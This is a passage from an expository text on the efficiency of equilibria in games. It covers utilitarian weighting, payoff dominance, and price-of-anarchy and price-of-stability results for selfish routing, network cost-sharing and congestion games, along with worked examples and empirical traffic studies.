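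If a = b, Ann and Bob always end up equal in the first lottery and always unequal in the second. As Greaves notes, people who value equality for its own sake therefore have a reason to reject the Pareto condition.

The standard objection to using the theorem to support a plain sum is that the theorem does not determine the weights. In the Left–Right game, weights of 1 and 1 favour Left and weights of 1 and 3 favour Right, and both pairs are consistent with all three premises. Greaves accepts this objection.

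Harsanyi replied, in a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote, that a rational and impartial person must act as if they compared people's utilities, even if they lack the facts to do so objectively. This explains why anyone who ranks all the lotteries in line with the premises is committed to some weights, but it does not show which weights to use. In the later entry, Harsanyi argued that we can estimate other people's utilities from their circumstances and psychological characteristics. We will often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he thought that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful.

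Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If levels of well-being are comparable, this principle implies that the weights are equal. Swapping Ann's and Bob's levels must leave the sum unchanged, so their utility scales must be the same apart from a constant.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, fix the weights by a normative judgment about how to compare people's gains and losses. They rescale each person's utilities so that their worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1, and count equal differences on this scale as equal gains or losses for anyone. They then require that if two people have opposite preferences between two options, equally strong on this scale, and everyone else is indifferent, the options are equally good overall. Together with Harsanyi's premises,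 this requirement leads to an unweighted sum of the rescaled utilities.

In the Left–Right game, the equilibrium payoffs become (1, 1/3) and (0.4, 1), with totals of 1.33 and 1.4, so both playing Right is best whatever units we began with. But the result depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose the row player had a third action that always paid them 0, and that paid the column player 10 if the column player chose Left. The row player would never use it, so the equilibria would stay the same. But the column player's scale would run up to 10, so the totals would become 1.1 and 0.7, and both playing Left would be best.

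Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a separate objection, that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not be proportional to well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total as one with 10 and one with 0, but their utilities sum to 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second. Harsanyi replied that if we use these utilities to choose policies, refusing to call them welfare only disguises what we are doing. Greaves defends him on the grounds that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory offered one. When payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the best equilibrium maximises their sum, which may differ from total well-being.

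### Payoff dominance

One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it. This criterion doesn't require comparing payoffs between players, because rescaling or shifting a player's payoffs never changes which of two equilibria that player prefers. In the three-strategy game, each player gets 3 when both play B, 1 when both play C and 0.75 in the mixed equilibrium, so both playing B payoff-dominates the other two equilibria. Maximising the sum, the minimum or the product (if payoffs are non-negative) would select an equilibrium that payoff-dominates all the others, though players may not choose it.

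The criterion often fails to select an equilibrium. In the Left–Right game, the row player prefers that both choose Left and the column player prefers that both choose Right, so neither equilibrium dominates the other. In chicken, the three equilibria have payoffs (7, 2), (2, 7) and about (4.67, 4.67), and none dominates another. With more players, a single player who prefers the other equilibrium is enough to prevent dominance. If each of n players is equally likely to prefer either of two equilibria, independently of the others, the probability that one dominates the other is 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two players and 1/512 for ten.

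### The zero point and the two ratios

Adding the same number to every payoff does not change which equilibrium has the highest total, but it does change the price of stability and the price of anarchy. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding 1 to every payoff lowers both ratios from 3 to 3.2/2.4, about 1.33. Subtracting 0.1 instead raises them to 1.0/0.2 = 5, and subtracting 0.2 makes the equilibrium total 0 and the ratios undefined. The highest possible total exceeds the equilibrium total by 0.8 in every version. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, restrict their welfare ratios to games with non-negative payoffs for this reason.

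The same problem arises when we turn costs into payoffs. In the two-driver example, the worst equilibrium takes 4 minutes in total and the optimum takes 3, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. If we instead give each driver a payoff of K minus their travel time, their incentives stay the same, but the price of anarchy becomes (2K − 3)/(2K − 4).

| K | Optimal total | Worst equilibrium total | Price of anarchy |
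|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 16 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 |

The ratio approaches 1 as K grows and increases without limit as K approaches 2. An upper bound on the ratio of costs therefore gives no bound on the ratio of payoffs. Ashlagi and colleagues note that in some classes of games the price of anarchy is bounded for costs but unbounded for payoffs.

Converting costs to payoffs road by road can even change the optimum. *The Power of Signaling* (2020) considers replacing the cost of each road in a network with a large constant minus that cost, to find payoff games with very inefficient equilibria. In its example, the price of anarchy after the conversion is at most 2, so the equilibria cannot be arbitrarily bad. Drivers also collect the constant once for every road they use, so a circular route that wastes time in the original game can be part of the optimum in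 the converted game.

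## Routing games, where every equilibrium falls short

Road traffic is a game with very many players, each of whom has almost no effect on the others. The model in Roughgarden (2007), *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, goes back to Wardrop in 1952 and treats traffic as a continuous stream of drivers. Each road has a *latency*, the time it takes to drive along it, which depends on the traffic x on the road and never falls as x rises. Every driver wants the fastest route to their destination. In equilibrium, no driver could save time by switching routes, so all the routes in use between the same two places take equally long.

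The total cost of a traffic pattern is the traffic on each road times that road's latency, summed over all roads. If there is one unit of traffic in all, the total cost is also the average travel time.

### Pigou's network

The economist Arthur Pigou described the smallest example in 1920. Two roads connect the same two towns. One takes 1 hour however many drivers use it, and the other takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it. The variable road is faster unless every driver uses it, in which case both roads take 1 hour. So in equilibrium everyone takes the variable road and needs 1 hour.

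If a share x takes the variable road, the average travel time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x².

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1/(3/4) = 4/3.

*The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) points out that at the optimum, drivers on the fixed road take twice as long as those on the variable road. A driver who switches to the variable road saves half an hour but slightly delays everyone already on it, by half an hour in total. Later switches save less and delay others more. When 90% of drivers are on the variable road, the next one to join saves 6 minutes and delays the others by 54 minutes in total.

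Nobody is better off in the equilibrium than at the optimum. At the optimum, half the drivers take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, while in the equilibrium everyone takes an hour. A toll on the variable road could keep some drivers off it, but without one, drivers on the fixed road have no reason to stay there.

### Braess's network

In 1968 Dietrich Braess found a network in which adding a road makes every driver slower. Two routes lead from the start to the destination. The northern route begins with a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and ends with a road that always takes 1 hour. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly, so each needs 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours.

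Suppose the government now connects the midpoints of the two routes with a link that takes no time to cross. Drivers can use it to combine the two variable roads and avoid both fixed ones. If a share z of drivers does this and the rest split evenly between the old routes, each variable road carries (1 + z)/2 of the traffic. The new route then takes 1 + z hours and the old routes take 3/2 + z/2. The new route is faster as long as z is below 1, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and the trip takes 2 hours.

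A driver who switches back to an old route alone saves no time. When everyone uses the variable roads, each of those roads takes an hour, so an old route also takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours. The variable roads would get faster only if many drivers left them together. But if everyone went back to the old routes, a single driver could use the link and arrive in 1 hour instead of 3/2.

The average travel time with the link is 3/2 + z²/2, which is lowest when nobody uses it. The optimum is therefore still 3/2, and the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

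Closing a road can thus help drivers, and Roughgarden's survey gives limits on how much. In networks with a single origin and destination, closing k roads can divide the travel time by at most k + 1, and for every k some network reaches this limit. If latencies are affine, meaning of the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative, closing any number of roads divides the travel time by at most 4/3. Leaving every road open therefore keeps the travel time within a factor of 4/3 of the best that closures can achieve. No efficient algorithm for choosing which roads to close can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

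### Why a better equilibrium cannot help

Let f be an equilibrium and g any other way of routing the same drivers. Write fₑ and gₑ for the traffic on road e, and ℓₑ for its latency. Imagine that all travel times stay at their equilibrium values ℓₑ(fₑ) while the drivers move from f to g. Each driver was already on a fastest route at those times, so the total cannot fall:

Σ fₑ ℓₑ(fₑ) ≤ Σ gₑ ℓₑ(fₑ).

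Call this the equilibrium inequality. If g is also an equilibrium, the same holds with f and g exchanged. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

Σ (fₑ − gₑ)(ℓₑ(fₑ) − ℓₑ(gₑ)) ≤ 0.

Latency never falls as traffic rises, so no term in this sum can be negative, and every term must be zero. Each road therefore has the same latency in both equilibria, so every trip takes the same time in both and the totals are equal.

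The best equilibrium is then no better than the worst, and the price of stability equals the price of anarchy. A navigation service that proposed an equilibrium to all drivers could not reduce the total by choosing carefully which one to propose. This changes if there are only a few drivers, as in the two-driver example, where one equilibrium took 3 minutes in total and another took 4. It also changes if drivers accept routes slightly slower than the fastest, the case that Cheng and Jiang (2026) study in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*

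Routing games have a potential function, which explains what the equilibrium minimises instead of total travel time. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed in 1956 that the equilibria are exactly the traffic patterns that minimise

Φ(f) = Σ ∫ ℓₑ(x) dx, with each integral running from 0 to fₑ.

The integral adds up the delay each driver would meet if drivers entered the road one after another, so it leaves out the delay that later drivers cause to earlier ones. In Pigou's network, Φ is x²/2 + 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 1, while the total delay is x² + 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 1/2.

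### The 4/3 bound

Pigou's and Braess's networks have the same price of anarchy, and no network with affine latencies has a higher one. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this bound in 2002 for any number of roads, origins and destinations. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses later found a shorter proof, which Hoefer presents in the lecture slides *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*.

Let f be an equilibrium, g any other routing of the same drivers, and C(f) and C(g) their total costs. The proof starts from the equilibrium inequality, C(f) ≤ Σ gₑ ℓₑ(fₑ). Adding and subtracting gₑ ℓₑ(gₑ) for each road turns the right-hand side into C(g) plus a correction:

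C(f) ≤ C(g) + Σ gₑ (ℓₑ(fₑ) − ℓₑ(gₑ)).

For an affine latency aₑx + bₑ, the constant bₑ cancels, and each term of the correction equals aₑ gₑ (fₑ − gₑ). The product gₑ(fₑ − gₑ) is at most fₑ²/4, because the difference between the two is a square:

fₑ²/4 − gₑ(fₑ − gₑ) = (fₑ/2 − gₑ)² ≥ 0.

Each term is therefore at most aₑfₑ²/4. This is at most a quarter of fₑ(aₑfₑ + bₑ), the cost of road e in the equilibrium. Summing over the roads gives

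C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4,

so C(f) ≤ (4/3) C(g). Since g can be any routing, it can be the optimum, which proves the bound.

In Pigou's network, every step holds with equality. The variable road has b = 0 and carries half as much traffic at the optimum as in equilibrium, so the square is zero. The fixed road carries no traffic in equilibrium and has zero slope, so it adds nothing to the correction.

### Steeper latencies

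Suppose the variable road in Pigou's network takes x^d hours instead of x. Everyone still uses it in equilibrium and needs 1 hour. The average travel time is x^(d+1) + 1 − x, which is lowest when (d + 1)x^d = 1. Substituting this value of x gives an optimal average of 1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d), so the price of anarchy is

1 / (1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d)).

Roughgarden proved that this is also the highest price of anarchy in any network whose latencies are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients, so two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst case. The proof above works here with only 1/4 replaced by d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d).

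| Degree d | Share on the variable road at the optimum | Their travel time (hours) | Average at the optimum (hours) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.33 | 0.615 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.465 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.09 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

With d = 100, the variable road is almost free-flowing until nearly everyone is on it. Sending fewer than 5% of drivers to the fixed road is enough to cut the travel time of the rest from an hour to about 36 seconds. But a driver on the fixed road could save almost the whole hour by switching, so the equilibrium travel time stays at 1 hour whatever d is. The optimal average travel time approaches 0 as d grows, so the price of anarchy rises without limit, roughly as d/ln d.

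The loss is also unbounded if latency rises without limit near a road's capacity, as *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) notes for latencies of the form 1/(u − x), where u is the capacity. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between such a road with u = 1.01 and a road that always takes 100 minutes. In equilibrium everyone takes the first road and needs 1/0.01 = 100 minutes. At the optimum, about 9% take the second road and the average is about 18 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 5.5. If u = 1.1 and the second road takes 10 minutes, it is about 2.2. If the second road takes 1/(u − 1) minutes, as in both examples, the price of anarchy grows without limit as u approaches 1.

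### Simulations of real road networks

Transport engineers often model a road's latency as a constant plus a multiple of x⁴, for which the worst case is 2.15. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used a steeper curve with x¹⁰, based on another researcher's fit to traffic data. They took the main roads of Boston, London and New York, with their lengths and lane counts, from Google Maps, and modelled all the traffic as travelling from one place to another. They computed the equilibrium by minimising the potential function, and the optimum by minimising total travel time.

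For trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, the price of anarchy peaked at about 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. The peak was 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. Youn and colleagues say Boston drivers waste 30% of their travel time, but that figure is the excess over the optimal time. The excess is 23% of the time drivers actually spend. Braess's paradox also appeared in all three cities. Closing any one of 6 of Boston's 246 road segments reduced travel times, as did closing any one of 7 in London or 12 in New York.

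These are peak values, and the ratio depends heavily on how much traffic there is. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019), it is 1 in all three cities when traffic is light, fluctuates at intermediate volumes and returns to 1 when traffic is heavy. Pigou's network behaves similarly. With half a unit of traffic, everyone takes the variable road both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so the ratio is 1. With r units, where r is at least 1, the equilibrium total is r and the optimum is r − 1/4. The ratio falls from 4/3 at r = 1 to 1.03 at r = 10, because the loss stays at 1/4 while the total grows. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that the roads are so full that no routing would help much. The ratio does not return to 1 in every network, however. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs simple networks in which it stays above a bound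 greater than 1 at every traffic volume.

Real drivers also rarely choose between roads as different as Pigou's, where one takes no time when empty and the other takes an hour. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, found that close to 80% of the commuters they tracked in Singapore used routes that, on empty roads, would take at most twice as long as the quickest one. If drivers consider only such routes, the worst-case ratio for polynomials of degree 4 falls from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 if the routes share no junctions along the way. For affine latencies without shared junctions, it falls from 4/3 to 8/7. Adding an hour to both of Pigou's roads gives a ratio of 8/7, because the latencies become 1 + x and 2, so everyone needs 2 hours in equilibrium, while the optimal average is 1.75.

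The most recent estimates are much lower than those of Youn and colleagues. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, computed the equilibrium and the optimum for five standard benchmark road networks.

| Network | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Anaheim | 1.01 |
| Barcelona | 1.02 |
| Berlin | 1.03 |
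| Eastern Massachusetts | 1.03 |
| Sioux Falls | 1.04 |

Part of the difference probably comes from the traffic each study modelled. Hoffmann and colleagues used the trips in the data sets, which in Barcelona run between 2,078 pairs of places, while Youn and colleagues sent everyone between the same two points and looked for the volume with the highest ratio. The assumed latencies matter too. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, estimated both the trips and the latencies in Eastern Massachusetts from traffic data and found an average ratio of around 1.5.

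Unlike in Pigou's network, the optimum in Barcelona increases travel times for 17.5% of the pairs of places, even though total travel time falls. The optimum is also unstable, but often only slightly, since for 80% of the pairs the slowest route in use takes less than a minute longer than the fastest.

### Measurements of actual trips

These figures all come from models of how drivers choose routes, but *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) measured real journeys in Singapore. It used data from 15,875 students who carried sensors for up to four days, which recorded their location every 13 seconds. It compared their morning trips to school with Google's estimates of how long the same trips would take without congestion. Total travel time at the optimum cannot be lower than on empty roads, so the ratio of the two totals is an upper bound on the price of anarchy. The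 ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), used Google's times for heavy and light traffic and put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22.

The bound can be far above the true value because it includes congestion that no rerouting could remove. In the network with latencies 1 + x and 2, the same comparison gives 2/1 = 2, while the price of anarchy is 8/7. The price of anarchy for cars could therefore be close to 1 despite the figure of 1.86.

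Monnot and colleagues also checked whether the students' trips looked like an equilibrium. Among those who always used the same means of transport, about 94% kept to the same route. The researchers then compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, by the same means of transport. The others took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. The routes were stable but often not the fastest, so the measured loss includes poor individual choices as well as the delays that drivers cause each other.

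*Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions* (Google Research, 2026) tested whether different routes would speed up traffic. In ten large US cities, Google Maps steered some trips away from selected roads to alternatives with similar travel times. Rerouting a small fraction of trips measurably raised driving speeds citywide. The drivers' usual routes were therefore not optimal, although the experiment did not measure how far they were from the optimum.

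## How good the best of several equilibria must be

When a road network has so many drivers that each one barely affects traffic, all its equilibria have the same total payoff. With a limited number of players, one game may have both a good equilibrium and a very bad one. If the game has a potential function, a short proof often gives a limit on how far the best equilibrium can fall short of the optimum.

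### Sharing the cost of a network

Anshelevich and colleagues developed the argument for a game in which k players build a network. Each player chooses a path of links to connect two points. Every link has a fixed cost, split equally among the players who use it, so the total cost is the sum of the costs of the links in use. Each additional user lowers the others' share of a link's cost, unlike on a road, where each additional driver slows the others down. Anshelevich and colleagues consider only pure equilibria.

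Suppose k players have the same start and destination, and can choose between a link that costs 1 and a link that costs k, with each link's cost split equally among its users. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays k/k = 1. A player who switches alone to the cheap link pays its full cost of 1, so nobody gains by switching and this is an equilibrium. Its total cost is k, while the optimum is 1. If everyone uses the cheap link, each pays 1/k and nobody wants to switch. This equilibrium achieves the optimum, so the price of stability is 1.

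No equilibrium can cost more than k times the optimum. Procaccia (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy*, proves this by considering a player who switches from their equilibrium path to the path they would take at the optimum. At worst, this player pays the full cost of every link on the new path. At most k players split each link at the optimum, so the full cost is at most k times what the player would pay there. No player in an equilibrium can save money by switching, so each player's equilibrium cost is at most k times their cost at the optimum. Summing over the players gives the same bound for the total.

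### The potential-function method

Let cₑ be the cost of link e and xₑ the number of players who use it, and write H(m) for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The potential of an outcome is

Φ = Σ cₑ H(xₑ) = Σ cₑ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/xₑ),

where the sum runs over all links in use. A player who joins a link with x users pays cₑ/(x + 1), and the potential rises by the same amount. A player who leaves a link with x users saves cₑ/x, and the potential falls by that amount. So whenever one player changes path, Φ changes by exactly the change in that player's cost, and an outcome with the lowest potential is therefore an equilibrium.

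The potential also stays close to the total cost C. Each link in use adds at least cₑ to Φ, because H(xₑ) is at least 1, and at most cₑ H(k), because no link has more than k users. Let s be an outcome with the lowest potential and s* the optimum. Then

C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ H(k) · C(s*).

The game therefore has an equilibrium that costs at most H(k) times the optimum. If players start at the optimum and take turns making moves that save them money, any equilibrium they reach also meets this bound, because each move lowers Φ. Anshelevich and colleagues found that such sequences of moves can be exponentially long in the number of players.

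The bound also holds for links whose cost rises with the number of users, as long as each additional user adds no more to the cost than the one before. It still holds if a link can take only a limited number of users.

### Four players who leave a shared link

Anshelevich and colleagues give an example that reaches the bound. In the four-player version, all players start at the same point and have different destinations. They can share a link that costs 1.01 and continue to their destinations for free, or each can use a private link, which costs 1 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2, 1/3 for player 3 and 1/4 for player 4. All links work in one direction only. The optimum is for everyone to share, at a total cost of 1.01.

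| Players on the shared link | Each pays | Next player to leave | Cost of that player's private link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.2525 | 4 | 0.2500 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.3367 | 3 | 0.3333 |
| 1, 2 | 0.5050 | 2 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 1.0100 | 1 | 1.0000 |

Player 4 saves only 0.0025 by leaving, but this raises the others' shares, so player 3 wants to leave too, and in the end everyone uses a private link. The total cost is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12, or about 2.08. There is no other equilibrium, because if m players share the link, each pays 1.01/m, and at least one of them has a private link that costs 1/m or less and would leave. The price of stability is therefore 2.08/1.01, or about 2.06, and it approaches 25/12 as the cost of the shared link approaches 1.

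With k players and private links costing 1, 1/2, …, 1/k, the ratio approaches H(k), so the general bound cannot be lower. H(k) is roughly the natural logarithm of k plus 0.58.

| Players | Highest price of anarchy, k | Highest price of stability, H(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.39 |

### Links that work in both directions

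The example depends on one-way links. If the links worked in both directions, all four players could take player 4's private link and then travel back through the free links to their own destinations. Each would pay 1/16, and nobody would want to switch.

The optimum can still be unstable in such networks, which researchers call undirected. Suppose two players each want a connection to the same source. Each has a direct link to it that costs 1, and a link between the players costs 0.51. The cheapest network uses one direct link and the link between the players, and costs 1.51. The player who connects through the other pays 0.5 for half of the direct link and 0.51 for the link between them, or 1.01 in total, so they would save 0.01 by using their own direct link. In equilibrium both players use their direct links and the total is 2, so the price of stability is about 1.32. It approaches 4/3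 as the cost of the link between them falls towards 0.5. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that 4/3 is the maximum for two players with a common source, which is below H(2) = 1.5.

For larger numbers of players, the maximum is unknown. *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (2012) lowered the general upper bound by a fraction of order 1/k⁴, where k is the number of players. Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014) lowered it to just above H(k/2) for large k in *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*. That is only about 0.69 below H(k), so the bound still grows without limit. The worst example they knew of had a price of stability of about 2.25.

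Researchers have made more progress on games in which the players share a source. In a *broadcast* game, every point in the network other than the source belongs to a player who wants to connect to the source, as in the two-player example. Lee and Ligett, in *Improved Bounds on the Price of Stability in Network Cost Sharing Games*, proved an upper bound for these games that grows like log log log *n*, where *n* is the number of players. Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli (2020), in *The price of stability for undirected broadcast network design*, proved that a constant bound holds for any number of players. Lee and Ligett cite an example with a ratio of 1.818, so the constant must be at least that large.

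In a *multicast* game, some points are junctions that belong to no player. *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) gives a bound for this case that grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the number of players. *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (2016) proves a constant bound for networks in which no two junctions are directly linked, and names the remaining multicast games as the main open problem. Since then, no one seems to have published a proof of a constant bound for all multicast games or for undirected networks in general.

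### Roads with a limited number of drivers

The potential function for shared links is a special case of one that Robert Rosenthal found in 1973 for *congestion games*. In these games, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. As Gairing (2014) explains in *Quantifying the Efficiency of Congestion Games*, the potential is the sum, over all resources, of the cost with one user, the cost with two users, and so on up to the current number of users.

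Suppose latencies are affine, so that each road takes ax + b minutes when x drivers use it, with its own a and b. A road with x drivers adds ax² + bx to the total travel time C and ax(x + 1)/2 + bx to the potential Φ. Φ is therefore never more than C and never less than half of it. If s has the lowest potential and s* is the optimum, then

C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(s*) ≤ 2C(s*),

so the price of stability is at most 2.

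This argument uses only the fact that s has the lowest potential. A sharper bound also uses the fact that s is an equilibrium. Let xₑ be the number of drivers on road e in s, and yₑ the number at the optimum. A driver who switches alone from s to their optimal route meets at most xₑ + 1 drivers on each road, including themselves. Since no driver gains by switching, adding up over all drivers gives

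C(s) ≤ Σ yₑ (aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ).

Now multiply this inequality by β = 1/√3, about 0.577, and add it to Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*). To turn the result into a bound on C(s), it is enough to check one inequality for each road:

(y² + y)/2 + β(xy + y) − (x² + x)/2 − βx² ≤ (1 + β)y² − x².

The inequality holds for all whole numbers x and y from 0 upwards, and both sides are equal if y = 1 and x is 0 or 1. The argument still works with the constants bₑ included, and it gives C(s) ≤ (1 + 1/√3) C(s*). The price of stability is therefore at most about 1.58. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed in 2005 that some games come arbitrarily close to this ratio, and Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2006 that none exceeds it.

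### The worst equilibrium and smoothness

The inequality for drivers who switch alone holds in every equilibrium, whether or not its potential is the lowest, so it also limits the price of anarchy. For whole numbers x and y,

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

If y = 1, for example, the inequality becomes (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which fails only when x is strictly between 1 and 2. Applying the inequality to each road gives C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s), so C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*). Gairing credits the exact price of anarchy for linear costs to two 2005 papers, one by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias and one by Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein.

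In 2009 Roughgarden turned this reasoning into a general method. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s),

where Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is what player i would pay by switching alone from s to their strategy in s*. If s is an equilibrium, no player gains by this switch, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side. Rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ). For roads with affine travel times, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. Procaccia's proof for shared links also fits the pattern, with λ = k and μ = 0. The argument doesn't need a potential function, and it covers mixed equilibria too, because both inequalities survive averaging over the players' random choices.

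Gairing's slides reproduce a textbook example that reaches 5/2 with only four drivers and three towns, P, Q and R. Each of the roads P→Q, P→R, Q→R and R→Q takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and the roads Q→P and R→P take no time. If everyone takes the direct road, each trip takes 1 minute and the total is 4. Suppose instead that everyone detours through the third town.

| Trip | Detour | Minutes on the detour | Minutes after switching alone to the direct road |
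|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | P→R→Q | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| P to R | P→Q→R | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Q to R | Q→P→R | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| R to Q | R→P→Q | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

No driver gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and its total is 10. The direct routes are also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

Every driver in the table is indifferent between the detour and the direct road, as were the players on the expensive link in the cost-sharing game. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any congestion game that attains the highest price of anarchy for its class, each player is indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their choice at the optimum. They also consider games in which players would lose by switching. If S is the sum of what each player would lose by switching alone to their optimal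 choice, divided by the equilibrium's total cost, the smoothness argument lowers the bound from 5/2 to (5/3)/(2/3 + S), which is 5/3 for S = 1/3. Hill and colleagues compute tighter bounds for some types of cost, and these remain valid when drivers pay tolls.

The two guarantees differ more when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. If travel times are polynomials of degree d with no negative coefficients, Φ is at least C/(d + 1), so the price of stability is at most d + 1. For d = 2, this bound is 3, while smoothness with λ = 115/19 and μ = 7/19 gives a price of anarchy of at most 115/12, about 9.58. Aland and colleagues proved in 2006 that the 115/12 bound is exact.

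### When only the last arrival counts

In these games the measure of an outcome is the sum of the players' costs. *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler, 2025) studies a network in which the aim is to get the last data packet to its destination as early as possible. All packets start at the same point at the same time. Each link lets in one packet per time step, and the others wait in order of arrival. In the paper's equilibria, each packet reaches every point on its route as early as it can, given the routes of the others.

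Suppose two packets reach a junction at each of the times 1, 2 and 3. From there a fast link to their destination takes 1 step and a slow link takes 3. If one packet from each of the first two pairs takes the slow link, those two arrive at times 4 and 5. The other four enter the fast link one after another, so all six arrive by time 5, which is optimal. But the second packet at the junction would arrive at time 3 if it waited one step for the fast link, and at time 4 if it took the slow link, so it waits and no packet enters the slow link at time 1. The next packet also arrives earlier by the fast link. Whichever of their best routes the last three packets choose, the final packet arrives at time 6, so the price of stability is 6/5.

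Schmand and colleagues construct longer chains of such junctions in which the price of stability approaches at least e/(e − 1), about 1.58. They prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in all chains of this kind. These ratios compare arrival times of the last packet, so they cannot be compared with the bounds on total travel time, even though 1.58 appears in both.

### The lowest potential and the best equilibrium

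The equilibrium with the lowest potential need not be the best one. The four players with a shared link show this when the shared link costs 1 and each private link costs 0.52. If everyone shares, each player pays 0.25 and would pay 0.52 by leaving, so the optimum is an equilibrium. If everyone uses a private link, each pays 0.52 and would pay 1 by returning to the shared link alone, so this is also an equilibrium. The potential is H(4) = 2.083 when everyone shares and 4 × 0.52 = 2.08 when nobody does. The equilibrium with the lowest potential therefore has a total cost of 2.08, more than twice the best equilibrium's total of 1.

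The H(k) bound is thus nearly exact for the outcome with the lowest potential, even though the price of stability in this game is 1. Finding the best equilibrium directly is harder. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that even deciding whether an equilibrium below a given cost exists is NP-hard.

The method also fails if the potential does not stay within a known factor of the total. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where the price of stability has no upper bound.

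### Games without a potential

Some natural changes to a game destroy its potential function. Anshelevich and colleagues found that this happens when players pay for a shared link in proportion to the traffic they send, instead of equally. The price of stability can then grow in proportion to k instead of log k, as it does in their example where traffic grows exponentially from one player to the next. Road games with drivers of different sizes may not even have a pure equilibrium. Gairing's slides include a network with one driver of size 1 and one of size 2, where one of them has a reason to switch whatever routes they choose. If travel times are linear, however, these games do have a potential function and a pure equilibrium.

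One way to show that a game has no potential is to find a cycle in which every move benefits the player who makes it. A potential would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives such a cycle for a game where players buy links that work only at chosen moments. Each player wants to reach all the others through few links, and a message can only use links in the order of their times. In the cycle, three players keep adding and dropping direct links to the same fourth player, and the links are back to their starting arrangement after six moves. For large numbers of players, Bui-Xuan and colleagues still obtain a bound on the price of stability that is proportional to the price of a link.

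Their game is a variant of the *network creation game*, which Fabrikant and colleagues introduced in 2003. Each player in that game can buy permanent links to any others at a fixed price, and everyone can use every link. A player's cost is what they spend on links plus the sum of their distances to all the others, where distance is the number of links on the shortest path between two players. Bui-Xuan and colleagues note that the network creation game can also have cycles of improving moves.

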